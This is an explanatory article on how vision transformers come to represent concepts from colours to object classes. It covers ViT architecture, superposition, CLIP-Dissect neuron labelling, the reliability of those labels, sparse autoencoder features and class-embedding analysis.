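# How visual concepts, from colours to object classes, emerge in vision transformers during training

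## Vision transformers, concepts and the two meanings of emergence

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of identical layers. In each layer, every patch can draw information from every other patch. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues built the ViT in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) by changing as little as they could of the transformer, a network that already dominated language processing. Until then, computer vision had mostly used convolutional networks (CNNs), whose early layers combine only neighbouring pixels.

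Researchers who look inside trained image models find parts that respond to concepts people can name, such as green, woven cloth or dogs. In CNNs, these concepts appear in a rough order, with colours and edges in the first layers and whole objects in the last. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, found much the same order in ViTs, which is a little surprising because a ViT's architecture does not require it. People use the word "emergence" both for this order across layers and for the order in which a model learns concepts during training, which may be different.

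### One image through a base-size ViT

A photograph of 224×224 pixels, cut into squares of 16×16, gives 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network multiplies these by a trained matrix to get a vector of 768 numbers. (The match is a coincidence, since a 32×32 patch holds 3,072 numbers and still ends up as 768.) It then adds a position embedding, a trained vector that marks the patch's place in the picture. The results are the patch tokens. They are joined by one extra vector, the CLS token (short for "classification"), which starts out the same for every image. It has no patch and is used to gather information about the whole picture. So 197 tokens enter the first block.

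A base-size ViT has 12 blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between places in the image, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The attention layer has 12 heads that run in parallel. Each head computes three shorter vectors from every token, called the query, key and value. For each token, the head compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. The MLP expands each token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function and shrinks them back to 768.

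Leaving out a normalisation step, the arithmetic of a block is short:

z′ = z + Attention(z)

z″ = z′ + MLP(z′)

Here z stands for the incoming tokens. The "z +" and "z′ +" are residual connections, also called skip connections. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced them to make very deep CNNs trainable. The idea was that a layer would then only have to learn a change to its input. As a side effect, whatever one block adds to the sum stays there until a later block cancels it. This matters a lot when looking for concepts, because if "green" is readable in block 9, block 1 may have added it.

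This effect is strong in ViTs. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) found that the ratio of the size of what passes along the residual connection to the size of what the block adds is much higher in ViTs than in a residual CNN. When they trained ViTs with no residual connections in one chosen block, the layers before that block had very little in common with the layers after it.

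When training uses labels, a classifier predicts the object's class from the CLS token after block 12. Researchers interested in concepts study the outputs of earlier blocks. From here on, a neuron means one coordinate of a block's output, so a base-size ViT has 768 neurons per block and 9,216 in all. Each neuron has 197 values per image, one per token, so researchers have to choose one token or average over several.

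### What a convolutional network has that a ViT lacks

A CNN slides small filters across the picture. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) gives the example of a 5×5 filter, where a first-layer neuron connects only to a region of 5×5 pixels in three colours. Training cannot make that neuron respond to a dog that fills the frame. A second layer of 5×5 filters reaches 9×9 pixels, and a third reaches 13×13. The area that can influence a neuron is its receptive field. According to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve, and the pixels that matter in practice fill only a fraction of the theoretical field. A CNN's architecture therefore forces it to start with small, simple things.

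A ViT has almost none of this. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that their design uses the image's two-dimensional layout when cutting the patches and hardly anywhere else. At the start of training, the position embeddings carry no information about which patches are neighbours, so the model has to learn this from data. Attention in block 1 can already draw on all 196 patches.

Trained ViTs use this freedom only partly. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head gathers information. In the lowest layers, some heads already attended across most of the image, while others attended mainly to nearby regions, somewhat like the early filters of a CNN. Raghu and colleagues saw the same mixture in the low layers and only long-range heads in the highest ones. They also found that large ViTs need a lot of data to learn the locality that is built into a CNN. Large ViTs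 trained on about 300 million images had short-range heads in their early layers, but the same designs trained only on the 1.3 million images of the standard ImageNet dataset did not, and they were much less accurate.

Block 1 of a ViT can draw on the whole image, but it is still only one round of attention followed by one MLP. Recognising a dog from any angle probably takes more steps than that. Dorszewski and colleagues similarly suggest that complex concepts may need the non-linear steps that come with depth. If they are right, the simple-to-complex order in ViTs is less surprising than it first looks, because ViTs, like CNNs, can do only a limited amount of computation per layer.

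### Neurons, features and concepts

A concept is a property that a person can name. Some neurons stand for a single concept, but many don't. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an older CNN, InceptionV1, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite the neuron showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets rather than some subtle trait they had in common. Such a neuron is usually called "polysemantic".

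The leading explanation for this untidiness is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. For example, red, green and blue could be arrows 120 degrees apart, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). The neuron for the horizontal axis then reacts to all three colours, with its value rising for red and falling for green and blue. Projecting an input onto the red arrow gives a score for red, which is 1 for pure red and −0.5 for pure green or blue. Ignoring negative scores removes the error for pure colours. But when red and green appear together, each scores only 0.5, and when all three appear, they cancel to zero.

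The trick therefore works only when few features are active at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this with small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They gave a network two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When all the features were usually active, it kept only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They acknowledge that nobody knows how far this applies to real networks. But photographs do seem to meet the condition, since any one picture contains very few of the objects that exist.

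*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less interference. If that holds in image models, inspecting single neurons should work better for common concepts, like colours, than for rare ones, like a particular breed of dog.

Elhage and colleagues argue that single coordinates are worth studying only where the architecture treats them one by one, as a non-linear function does. In a ViT, this includes the 3,072 values in the middle of an MLP but not the running sum along the residual connections. One could rotate all the axes of that sum, adjust the weights to match and have exactly the same model. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the 768 outputs per block that an MLP adds to the sum. On this argument, there is less reason to expect these outputs to line up with concepts than the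 neurons of a CNN. Dorszewski and colleagues accept that models encode more concepts than they have neurons, and they set aside the neurons whose labels fitted poorly.

One way around the problem is to study features instead of single neurons. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in a layer, but the word has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions before leaning towards one. Here, a feature is any pattern of activation that a method extracts from a layer, whether or not a person can name it. The main tool for extracting features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of many.

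A linear probe tests for a concept that the researcher chooses in advance. The researcher collects images with and without the concept and fits a linear predictor to the activations of one layer. If the predictor does well, the concept can be read from that layer. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares its probes to thermometers because they measure the model without changing it. On ResNet-50, a residual CNN, probes for the ImageNet classes were wrong 99% of the time on raw pixels, 94% after the first residual block and 31% after the last.

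Scores like these show that classes become easier to read with depth, not that later layers add information about the picture. A later layer can't contain more of that information than the layer that feeds it, so the earlier layers already held the classes in a form that no linear predictor could use. Alain and Bengio also probed a network for handwritten digits before any training, and the error fell from 8% to 2% across its random layers. A good probe score therefore does not prove that training taught the layer anything, unless the same probe has been run on the untrained model for comparison.

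### Four ways to train the same network

What a ViT learns to represent also depends on its training task. Four tasks recur in this literature. In supervised training, the model learns to predict the label that people have given each image. The other three tasks don't use a fixed list of classes.

Two of them are self-supervised, meaning that the training signal comes from the data itself (Scardecchia, 2025, *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*). *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) presented DINO, a form of self-distillation. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of one image, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021)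 presented masked autoencoding (MAE), which hides about 75% of the patches and trains the model to rebuild the missing pixels. A small second network, the decoder, rebuilds them, and researchers discard it afterwards.

The last of the four is image-text matching, in which an image network and a text network learn together which text belongs to which picture. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP this way on 400 million pictures with text from the internet.

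These tasks encourage models to treat colour differently. DINO's training randomly shifts the colours of the crops, so a student that relies on exact shades will match its teacher badly. MAE's loss includes the error in every pixel value it scores, so predicting exact shades lowers the loss. The resulting models probably differ in how they represent colour.

### Layers and training time

Training changes a model's weights in small steps, over many passes (epochs) through the images. Researchers can save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, each containing all of the model's blocks. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) arrange the blocks from every checkpoint in a grid, with depth along one side and training time along the other. The grid below is an invented example for the feature "striped", with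 scores from 0 (undetectable) to 1 (perfectly detectable).

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 300 (finished) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 12 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Block 8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Block 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Block 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column shows emergence across layers. In the finished model, stripes are barely detectable in block 1 and clear from block 4 onwards. Each row shows emergence over training. In block 12, for example, stripes appear by epoch 10.

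In this imagined history, block 4 was the last to detect stripes. Somebody who saw only the last column would probably guess that block 4 learned to detect them first and the deeper blocks inherited them. Somebody who had followed only block 12 would know when the model learned to detect stripes, but not that block 4 was ever involved. A finished model also doesn't show the order in which two concepts were learned. If "green" is readable from block 1 and "dog" only from block 10, the model may have learned either one first, or both together.

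*From Colors to Classes* studied fully trained models. Dorszewski and colleagues downloaded four pretrained ViTs and labelled their neurons block by block. They also fine-tuned some of the models on new tasks and labelled their neurons again, but they did not examine any checkpoints from pretraining. When they write that ViTs "learn basic concepts initially", they mean in the initial layers, not early in training.

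If a concept really depends on an earlier one, the early blocks must learn their part first, so depth is a rough guide to the order of learning. But deep blocks can start learning before the early blocks have finished. Random layers already pass on usable information, as the digit network showed, and residual connections carry the patch tokens past the early blocks. Early blocks can also keep changing after the deep ones have found something that works. Järve and colleagues followed a small 12-block ViT through 300 epochs and found that when features changed layer during training, they moved mostly towards earlier layers, as the stripes do in the grid.

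## Labelling single neurons in finished models

Dorszewski and colleagues labelled thousands of neurons to find out what each block of a ViT responds to. They used CLIP-Dissect, an automatic method that finds the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly and picks the English word that fits them best, as scored by the image-text model CLIP. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) tested the method mainly on CNNs, with one small demonstration on a ViT. The labels give evidence about how concepts emerge across layers, not over training.

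### How CLIP-Dissect chooses a word

CLIP-Dissect needs a network to examine, a large set of probe images and a list of words. The images need no labels.

The method first uses only CLIP, which turns every image and every word into a vector. The inner product of an image vector and a word vector is high when the word fits the image. These products form a matrix with one row per image and one column per word.

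Next, the method runs the probe images through the network under study and records one activation per neuron per image. In a CNN, a neuron has a value at every position in the picture, so Oikarinen and Weng average these values. Dorszewski and colleagues don't report how they reduced a ViT neuron's 197 values to one.

Finally, the method compares each neuron's activations with each column of the matrix. The obvious choice would be cosine similarity, but it works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the output neurons of a ResNet-50, where the right answer is known because each neuron stands for one ImageNet class. Choosing among the 1,000 class names, cosine similarity found the right one for 16% of the neurons. A score called softWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information) found it for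 95%. For a word t and a neuron k, the score is

softWPMI(t, k) = Σ log(1 + w(x) · (p(t|x) − 1)) − λ · log p(t)

The sum runs over the probe images x. The weight w(x) is the assumed chance that x is a true example of what the neuron detects, and p(t|x) is CLIP's probability for the word t given the image. This probability comes from multiplying the image's row of the matrix by 10 and rescaling it so that the probabilities of all the words add up to one. A true example should count the word's probability in full, while any other image should make no difference, which means multiplying by 1. The expression inside the logarithm, w · p + (1 − w) · 1, is the weighted average of these two cases.

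The last term corrects for words that fit every neuron. In it, p(t) is the average fit of word t over all neurons in the layer, and Oikarinen and Weng set λ to 1.

Suppose there are only three probe images, and the choice is between "stripes" and "zebra". All the numbers are invented.

| Probe image | Weight w | p("stripes") | p("zebra") | Factor for "stripes" | Factor for "zebra" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
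| Zebra | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Striped shirt | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | | | | 0.25 | 0.18 |

If both words have a layer average of 0.1, "stripes" scores log(0.25/0.1) = 0.92 and "zebra" scores log(0.18/0.1) = 0.59, so the neuron gets the label "stripes" because of the shirt. If many other neurons in the layer also respond to stripes, raising the average for that word to 0.2, its score falls to 0.22 and the same neuron gets the label "zebra". A neuron's label therefore depends partly on the other neurons in its layer, and the correction makes it less likely that many of them get the same word.

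In practice, the weight w falls linearly from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. With 20,000 words sharing the probability, an average word gets 0.00005, so the factor for each of the hundred images is barely above 1 − w, which is 0.002 for the top image and 0.03 for the hundredth. A small rise in a word's probability therefore counts about 15 times as much on the top image as on the hundredth, even though their weights are nearly equal, and the top ten images have roughly a third of the total influence. Real scores are typically around 0.2, much lower than those in the example.

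### Four vision transformers, block by block

Dorszewski and colleagues ran this method on the MLP outputs of four base-size ViTs that had been trained differently. Each model has 12 blocks, with 768 of these output neurons per block. Of the 113,305 images in the probe set, 50,000 came from the ImageNet validation set and the rest from Broden, a collection of pictures with hand-labelled colours, textures and objects, made for an older method called Network Dissection. The word list was the 20,000 most common English words.

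CLIP-Dissect assigns a word to every neuron, even one that no word describes, so the weakest labels must be discarded. Oikarinen and Weng suggest ignoring labels that score below 0.16. Dorszewski and colleagues instead kept only the neurons that scored above their layer's mean, because scores vary with the probe images and the word list. This left 309 to 331 neurons per block on average, depending on the model.

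The surviving labels used only 1,450 of the 20,000 words. Dorszewski and colleagues sorted these into nine categories with the help of Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, then checked and adjusted them by hand. The words include 45 colours, 74 textures and materials, 449 objects and machines, 270 places and buildings, 254 natural elements and organisms, and 154 activities. The rest are names, abstract words and unknowns. They calculated each category's share of a block by counting neurons rather than words, so ten neurons labelled "blue" count as ten colour neurons but only one distinct concept.

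In all four models, colours are the largest category in block 1 and almost absent from block 12. Textures and materials are most common in the early and middle blocks, and become less common later but do not disappear. Objects and organisms start with a small share and dominate the late blocks. An early block has fewer than 100 distinct labels and a late block about twice as many, although the number of labelled neurons hardly changes. Labels repeat more often in the early blocks. In block 1 of the supervised ViT, 19 neurons have the label "green", even though softWPMI penalises words that fit many neurons. In late blocks, most labels occur once or twice.

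The models depart from this pattern in ways that partly reflect their training:

| Model | Training | Labelled neurons per block | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | Class labels of ImageNet-21k | 317 | Most distinct labels |
| DINOv2 (a later version of DINO) | Self-distillation on 142 million images | 323 | Places and activities peak in the middle blocks; distinct labels dip early and jump in the last block |
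| MAE | Rebuilding hidden patches | 331 | Fewest distinct labels; textures make up almost half of the middle blocks |
| CLIP | Matching images with text | 309 | Most objects in most blocks; activities make up about a quarter of the late blocks |

Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that CLIP has so many activity neurons because captions often describe what people are doing. That seems plausible, though a neuron labelled "golf" could instead be responding to smooth lawns. MAE's bias towards textures also makes sense, since filling in a missing patch often means continuing the surface around it.

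Colour information may still be present in the late blocks, since the residual connections can carry it from block 1. But these blocks add little that CLIP-Dissect would label with a colour word.

Dorszewski and colleagues also measured the complexity of the images that activated each neuron. They scored each neuron's five most activating images with ICNet, a network trained on 9,600 pictures that people had rated for visual complexity. The average score rises with depth in three of the models. In DINOv2 it peaks in the middle blocks, falls a little and rises again in the last block.

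This is the best support for the main result, because the ICNet scores don't depend on CLIP, the word list or the categories, and they cover all the neurons rather than only those above the threshold. However, visual complexity is only a rough stand-in for conceptual complexity, since a picture of a dog on a plain floor is visually simpler than one of a heap of gravel, even though a dog is the more complex concept.

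### The comparison with ResNet50

Dorszewski and colleagues used the same method to label neurons at five depths of a ResNet50. After thresholding, 32 neurons remained at the shallowest depth and 893 at the deepest. As in the ViTs, colours appeared in the early layers, textures in the middle and objects in the late layers. ViTs lack small receptive fields, so such fields can't be the only reason for this order.

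ResNet50 had more textures in its middle layers, where the ViTs already had more objects and natural elements. This difference could come from architecture, training or both. ResNet50 learned from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, while the supervised ViT learned from the much larger ImageNet-21k and the other three ViTs didn't learn from class labels at all. The ViT figures are also an average over four models with different shares of textures. A ViT trained as an MAE can have textures in almost half of its labelled middle-layer neurons, so training alone can make a big difference to this category. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would need to train a ResNet50 and a ViT on the same images with the same task.

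### What the word list and the threshold contribute

Some of the rise in distinct labels comes from the vocabulary. Only 45 colour words appear in the results, against 449 object words, so a block full of colour neurons can't have many different labels. But this limit can't explain the whole rise. If three quarters of a block's 320 labelled neurons were colour neurons, the block could still have 45 colour labels and 80 others, or 125 in total, and the early blocks have fewer than 100.

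It is also unclear whether the 19 neurons labelled "green" do the same thing. One might respond to dark green foliage and another to a green area at the edge of the picture, yet both would get the same label. The claim that early blocks encode fewer concepts is therefore less well supported than the claim that they encode different kinds of concepts, because the number of concepts counted depends on how many colour words English has.

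The threshold removes 57 to 60% of the neurons in the ViTs, so the published pattern describes a minority of them. The others may respond to mixtures of things, or to something specific that has no common name. Dorszewski and colleagues say that their threshold makes layers and models comparable but hides any real difference in how many neurons are interpretable. They report that with a fixed cut-off, DINOv2 would stand out with more concepts, but the results for the categories would stay the same. They are also confident that the models learned the concepts that pass the threshold.

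That last claim is a bit too strong. Oikarinen and Weng chose the cut-off of 0.16 so that the labels above it would average a rating of 0.75, where 1 means that a label fits most of a neuron's top ten images and 0.5 means that it fits about half. Many poor labels therefore score above the cut-off. The rated neurons came from two CNNs, and nobody has shown that a score of 0.16 means the same thing in a ViT. Dorszewski and colleagues' thresholds averaged between 0.17 and 0.21, so they are only slightly stricter.

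Dorszewski and colleagues concede that their categories are subjective and that other people would sort some words differently. They expect their main conclusions to hold anyway, and they are probably right, since few people would move "turquoise" or "telescope" to another category. Words with two meanings are more of a problem. "Orange" is in the colour category, so a neuron in a late layer that responds to the fruit would count as a colour neuron.

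### How often the labels are right

CLIP supplies the labels, and its associations can make them more or less accurate. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the output neurons of a ResNet-50 using probe images that contained no birds, and the method still named the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. But in early layers the same associations cause errors. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, the method gave the label "zebra" to a neuron that probably detected stripes and "underwater" to one that probably detected blue. It also missed that a third neuron responded to white backgrounds.

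Labelling errors like "zebra" and "underwater" make early layers look more advanced than they are. The true share of colours and textures in the early blocks may therefore be even higher than Dorszewski and colleagues report, which would strengthen their main result. For the same reason, the few object and animal labels in block 1 are weak evidence that such concepts appear that early.

Which layers have the best labels depends on the test. Oikarinen and Weng asked crowdworkers to rate from 1 to 5 how well labels matched a neuron's ten most activating images. In ResNet-50, labels for the first layer had the highest average, 3.90, compared with about 3.4 for the middle layers and 3.50 for the last layer tested. Across both of the CNNs they tested, labels averaged 3.57, against 2.61 for randomly chosen words. The gap is moderate, and random words scored higher than they should have, which suggests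 that the raters were rather generous.

In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) tested each label by giving it to an image generator and checking whether the resulting pictures activated the neuron more than ordinary photographs did. One of their two scores, the AUC, is the chance that a random generated picture activates the neuron more than a random photograph, so a label that scores 0.5 does no better than chance. In a ResNet18, scores were generally lower in the early layers than in the late ones, although CLIP-Dissect's AUC stayed high throughout. Part of this difference may come from the image generator, because "white objects" is a much vaguer prompt than "submarine".

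Both kinds of test can give full marks to an inexact label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that responds only to pets. If people rate only the top images, "animal" gets full marks along with "pet", because every pet is an animal. If the test only checks whether examples of the label activate the neuron, "dog" gets full marks along with "pet". A good test should give "pet" a higher score than either "animal" or "dog".

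They turned this into two checks on 18 scoring methods. The first check makes a correct label too narrow by randomly removing half of the images it applies to. The second makes it too broad by doubling the number of images it applies to. The score should drop both times. Ratings of top images never dropped when the label became too broad. When the label became too narrow, CoSy's AUC dropped for only 53% of neurons, and its other score dropped for 60%. The scores that passed both checks, such as correlation, use all the images. WPMI, the family of scores that CLIP-Dissect uses, passed with some settings and failed with others.

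Generated pictures of zebras would strongly activate the stripes neuron, so CoSy would give the wrong label "zebra" an excellent score. Crowdworkers would reject "zebra" if the top images included striped shirts, but they would accept it if the top ten all showed zebras. Neither test is good at detecting this kind of error, which CLIP-Dissect is known to make in early layers.

There is less evidence for ViTs, and it is less encouraging. Dorszewski and colleagues cite CoSy as a reason to trust CLIP-Dissect, but CLIP-Dissect's CoSy scores vary a lot between models. Kopf and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.95 for its labels near the end of a ResNet50, but only 0.78 in a supervised ViT-B/16, the size Dorszewski and colleagues used. A smaller ViT trained with DINO scored 0.95, so the architecture alone can't explain the lower score. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) repeated the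 test with other neurons in *LINE* and got 0.74 for ViT-B/16 and 0.76 for DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, compared with 0.87 for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet.

They also calculated the correlation between each neuron's activations and how well its label fitted each image, as judged by a different image-text model. The correlation was below 0.01 for CLIP-Dissect's labels on the two ViTs, but even LINE's own labels only reached about 0.03. A label that applies to one image in a thousand can't explain much of what a neuron does on the other 999. Both studies also scored randomly chosen neurons, without removing the poorly labelled ones as Dorszewski and colleagues did, so the labels in *From Colors to Classes* are probably better than these figures suggest.

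LINE tries to avoid the limits of a fixed word list. A language model proposes a label, an image generator illustrates it, the neuron's response becomes the label's score, and the language model uses the scores to propose a better label. This process changed one neuron's label from "pool table" to "weightlifting", which would move the neuron from the objects to the activities. For a quarter of the neurons on average, it found a label that scored higher than any in the starting list. That list contained only the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so CLIP-Dissect's 20,000 words may miss fewer of these better labels. LINE also kept its AUC above 0.8 in every layer that Zaigrajew and colleagues tested, including the earliest. I wouldn't read too much into that, because the label "zebra" can easily score well on this measure for a neuron that responds to stripes.

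A single word may also be too little to describe many neurons. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared the most popular labelling methods on two vision models, using crowdworkers' judgements of images from the whole range of activations instead of only the top ones. The best method overall describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. This fits Oikarinen and Weng's finding that their labels mostly matched the top 0.1% of images, while images in the top 1% and 5% often showed something only loosely related to the label. Colour labels fit these wider ranges better than object labels did.

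Colours also have a statistical advantage. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far a label's score on the probe images can stray from its true value. For the AUC, with n probe images and a concept that appears in a fraction ρ of them, the margin of error at confidence 1 − δ is

√( log(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

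The margin grows as the concept gets rarer. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures of each class, so a dog breed might appear in 50 of Dorszewski and colleagues' 113,305 images. If green is prominent in a tenth of them, the margin for the breed is about 14 times as wide as the margin for green. Yan and colleagues did not derive a margin for softWPMI, but rare concepts pose a similar problem, since 50 pictures can't fill a neuron's top 100. Specific labels in late blocks are therefore less reliable than colour labels in early ones. The broad pattern is more reliable than the individual labels, because mistaking one breed for another would not change the category.

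Yan and colleagues also propose checking the stability of a label by resampling the probe images many times, labelling the neuron again each time and seeing which words recur. Dorszewski and colleagues used one probe set and did not report such a test.

### The missing untrained network

Neither Dorszewski and colleagues nor Oikarinen and Weng, whose baseline used random words on trained networks, reported labels for a ViT with random weights. A random mixture of a patch's pixel values still depends on the patch's colour and brightness, so some neurons in block 1 might be labelled "green" before any training. If so, the colour labels in block 1 would partly reflect how images enter the network rather than what it has learned.

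Random weights are much less likely to produce neurons for violins or elephants, so the late blocks are better evidence of learning. Comparing against an untrained ViT would also be quick, because the model only has to be initialised, and Oikarinen and Weng labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes.

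## Splitting finished models into sparse features and clusters

On finished models, researchers have tried two main alternatives to labelling single neurons with CLIP. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions in the activations, while clustering groups similar patches. Both give roughly the same order across layers, from colours to classes, which suggests that the order does not depend on the neuron labels. They also reveal things that the labels missed, including a surprising amount of low-level detail in the last layer.

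### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train an SAE on the activations of a finished model without changing that model. The SAE's encoder turns the activations x of one token into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero. Its decoder tries to rebuild x from z. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, use the simplest version:

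z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

W_enc and W_dec are trained matrices, b_enc and b_dec are trained offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that adds λ for every unit of activity in z. A popular alternative, TopK, keeps only the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty.

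Researchers call each entry of z a latent. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction in the space of activations. When a latent has the value 3, the decoder adds three times that direction to the rebuilt activations. Training doesn't label the latent, so somebody has to look at the pictures that activate it to find out whether it stands for stripes or dogs.

Suppose that a layer has only two neurons. Green adds (0.8, 0.6) to their values, and striped adds (0.8, −0.6).

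| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Latent "green" | Latent "striped" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Zebra | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Watermelon | 1.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 has the same value for the lawn and the zebra. The latents separate them if the encoder computes

green = ReLU(0.625 × neuron 1 + 0.833 × neuron 2)

striped = ReLU(0.625 × neuron 1 − 0.833 × neuron 2)

and the decoder uses the two original directions.

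Reconstruction error alone wouldn't lead the SAE to this solution. It could also rebuild the lawn perfectly with one latent for each neuron, at values of 0.8 and 0.6. But these add up to 1.4, while the single latent "green" costs only 1. (All the directions here have length 1, so the costs are comparable.)

The same rule can also lead the SAE away from the concepts. The watermelon's penalty is 2 with "green" and "striped", but only 1.6 with a single latent that points along neuron 1. If the training images contain enough watermelons, the SAE may well give them their own latent.

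### Thousands of features labelled by hand

The broadest study of this kind, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), trained TopK SAEs on the layers of three base-size models (a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP). It accepted only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. It used the running sum along the residual connections, whereas Dorszewski and colleagues had labelled what each MLP adds to that sum.

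The researchers first tested whether features are easier to understand than neurons. For each layer, they drew 640 examples from a mixture of both, hid which was which, and rated each one as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. Sixteen students with no background in the field also rated examples. Both groups found the features more interpretable in every layer.

The researchers then labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. Colours and lines were typical of the early layers, and objects and other high-level concepts became more prominent in later layers. The three models showed similar patterns.

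Many early features respond to a single patch. One detects L-shaped corners, but only when the whole corner lies inside one patch. A few layers later, another feature detects the foreheads of many different animals. To recognise features like the corner detector, the researchers had to look at the patches that activated them most as well as whole photographs. CLIP-Dissect compares whole photographs with words, so it would probably label such a feature poorly.

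Other features are also hard to capture in a list of words. Each position detector responds to a certain row, column or patch, whatever the picture shows, and together they cover the whole image. In the supervised ViT's second layer, each curve detector responds most strongly to one angle, and together they cover all angles.

Features were hardest to interpret in the middle layers, where some responded to the gap between two objects or to a vanishing point. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) used a network to predict each MLP's output from sparse features of the same layer and all earlier ones. In one CLIP model, their best version explained at least 96% of the variance in the first and last layers, but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9. A feature that is easy to reconstruct can still be hard to name, but both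 problems make the middle layers the least understood. They also cast some doubt on the large share of textures that Dorszewski and colleagues found there, because a method that must choose a word may choose a texture when no word fits.

### From green to Granny Smith

The residual replacement model is a way to test whether late features depend on early ones, which their order across layers doesn't prove. It describes each layer by its SAE features and uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to a chosen class through important features in the next layer.

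For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the most important features in layers 0 to 5 of the supervised ViT respond to green. Features that detect round shapes appear in layer 6, one that detects round fruits appears in layer 8, and one that responds only to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9.

Granny Smiths are a convenient example because "green" and "round" almost define them, but the researchers also tested the method on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. Keeping only the selected features preserved 94% of the supervised ViT's class score, averaged over different numbers of features. The same procedure preserved 61% with neurons and 30% with randomly chosen features. Removing the selected features from one layer also weakened the selected features in later layers by about 55%, compared with 36% for random choices. Late features therefore seem to rely on particular early ones, but the method averages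 over all patches, so it can't show how attention moves information between them.

### Where class information forms

An older method needs no labels for features, because it uses the model's own classifier. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, took the matrix that a supervised ViT applies to the final CLS token and applied it to every token after every block. This ranks all the classes for each token. The score is

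r = 1 − (number of classes ranked above the correct one) / (number of classes)

With 1,000 classes, a token scores 1 if the correct class comes first and 0.75 if 250 others rank above it.

The average score rose over the blocks in all seven ViTs, for patch tokens as well as the CLS token. In a ViT with 32×32 patches, the patches that showed the object reached high scores in earlier blocks than the background patches, but both scored highly in the deep blocks. After the last block, the correct class ranked first for 61% of the patch tokens, even though the classifier was trained only on the CLS token.

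Patches can't do this alone, since the figure fell to 0.12%, roughly chance, when Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between patches. But even with every patch of the object removed from the input, 39% of the background tokens still ranked its class first, compared with 56% before. Some of the class information in the late blocks may therefore come from the background rather than the object.

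A low score in an early block means only that the final classifier can't identify the class there. Linear probes trained to identify the class did so more often than the final classifier in some inner layers. But the probe scores did not predict which patches mattered for the model's decision, so a probe can find class information that the model doesn't use.

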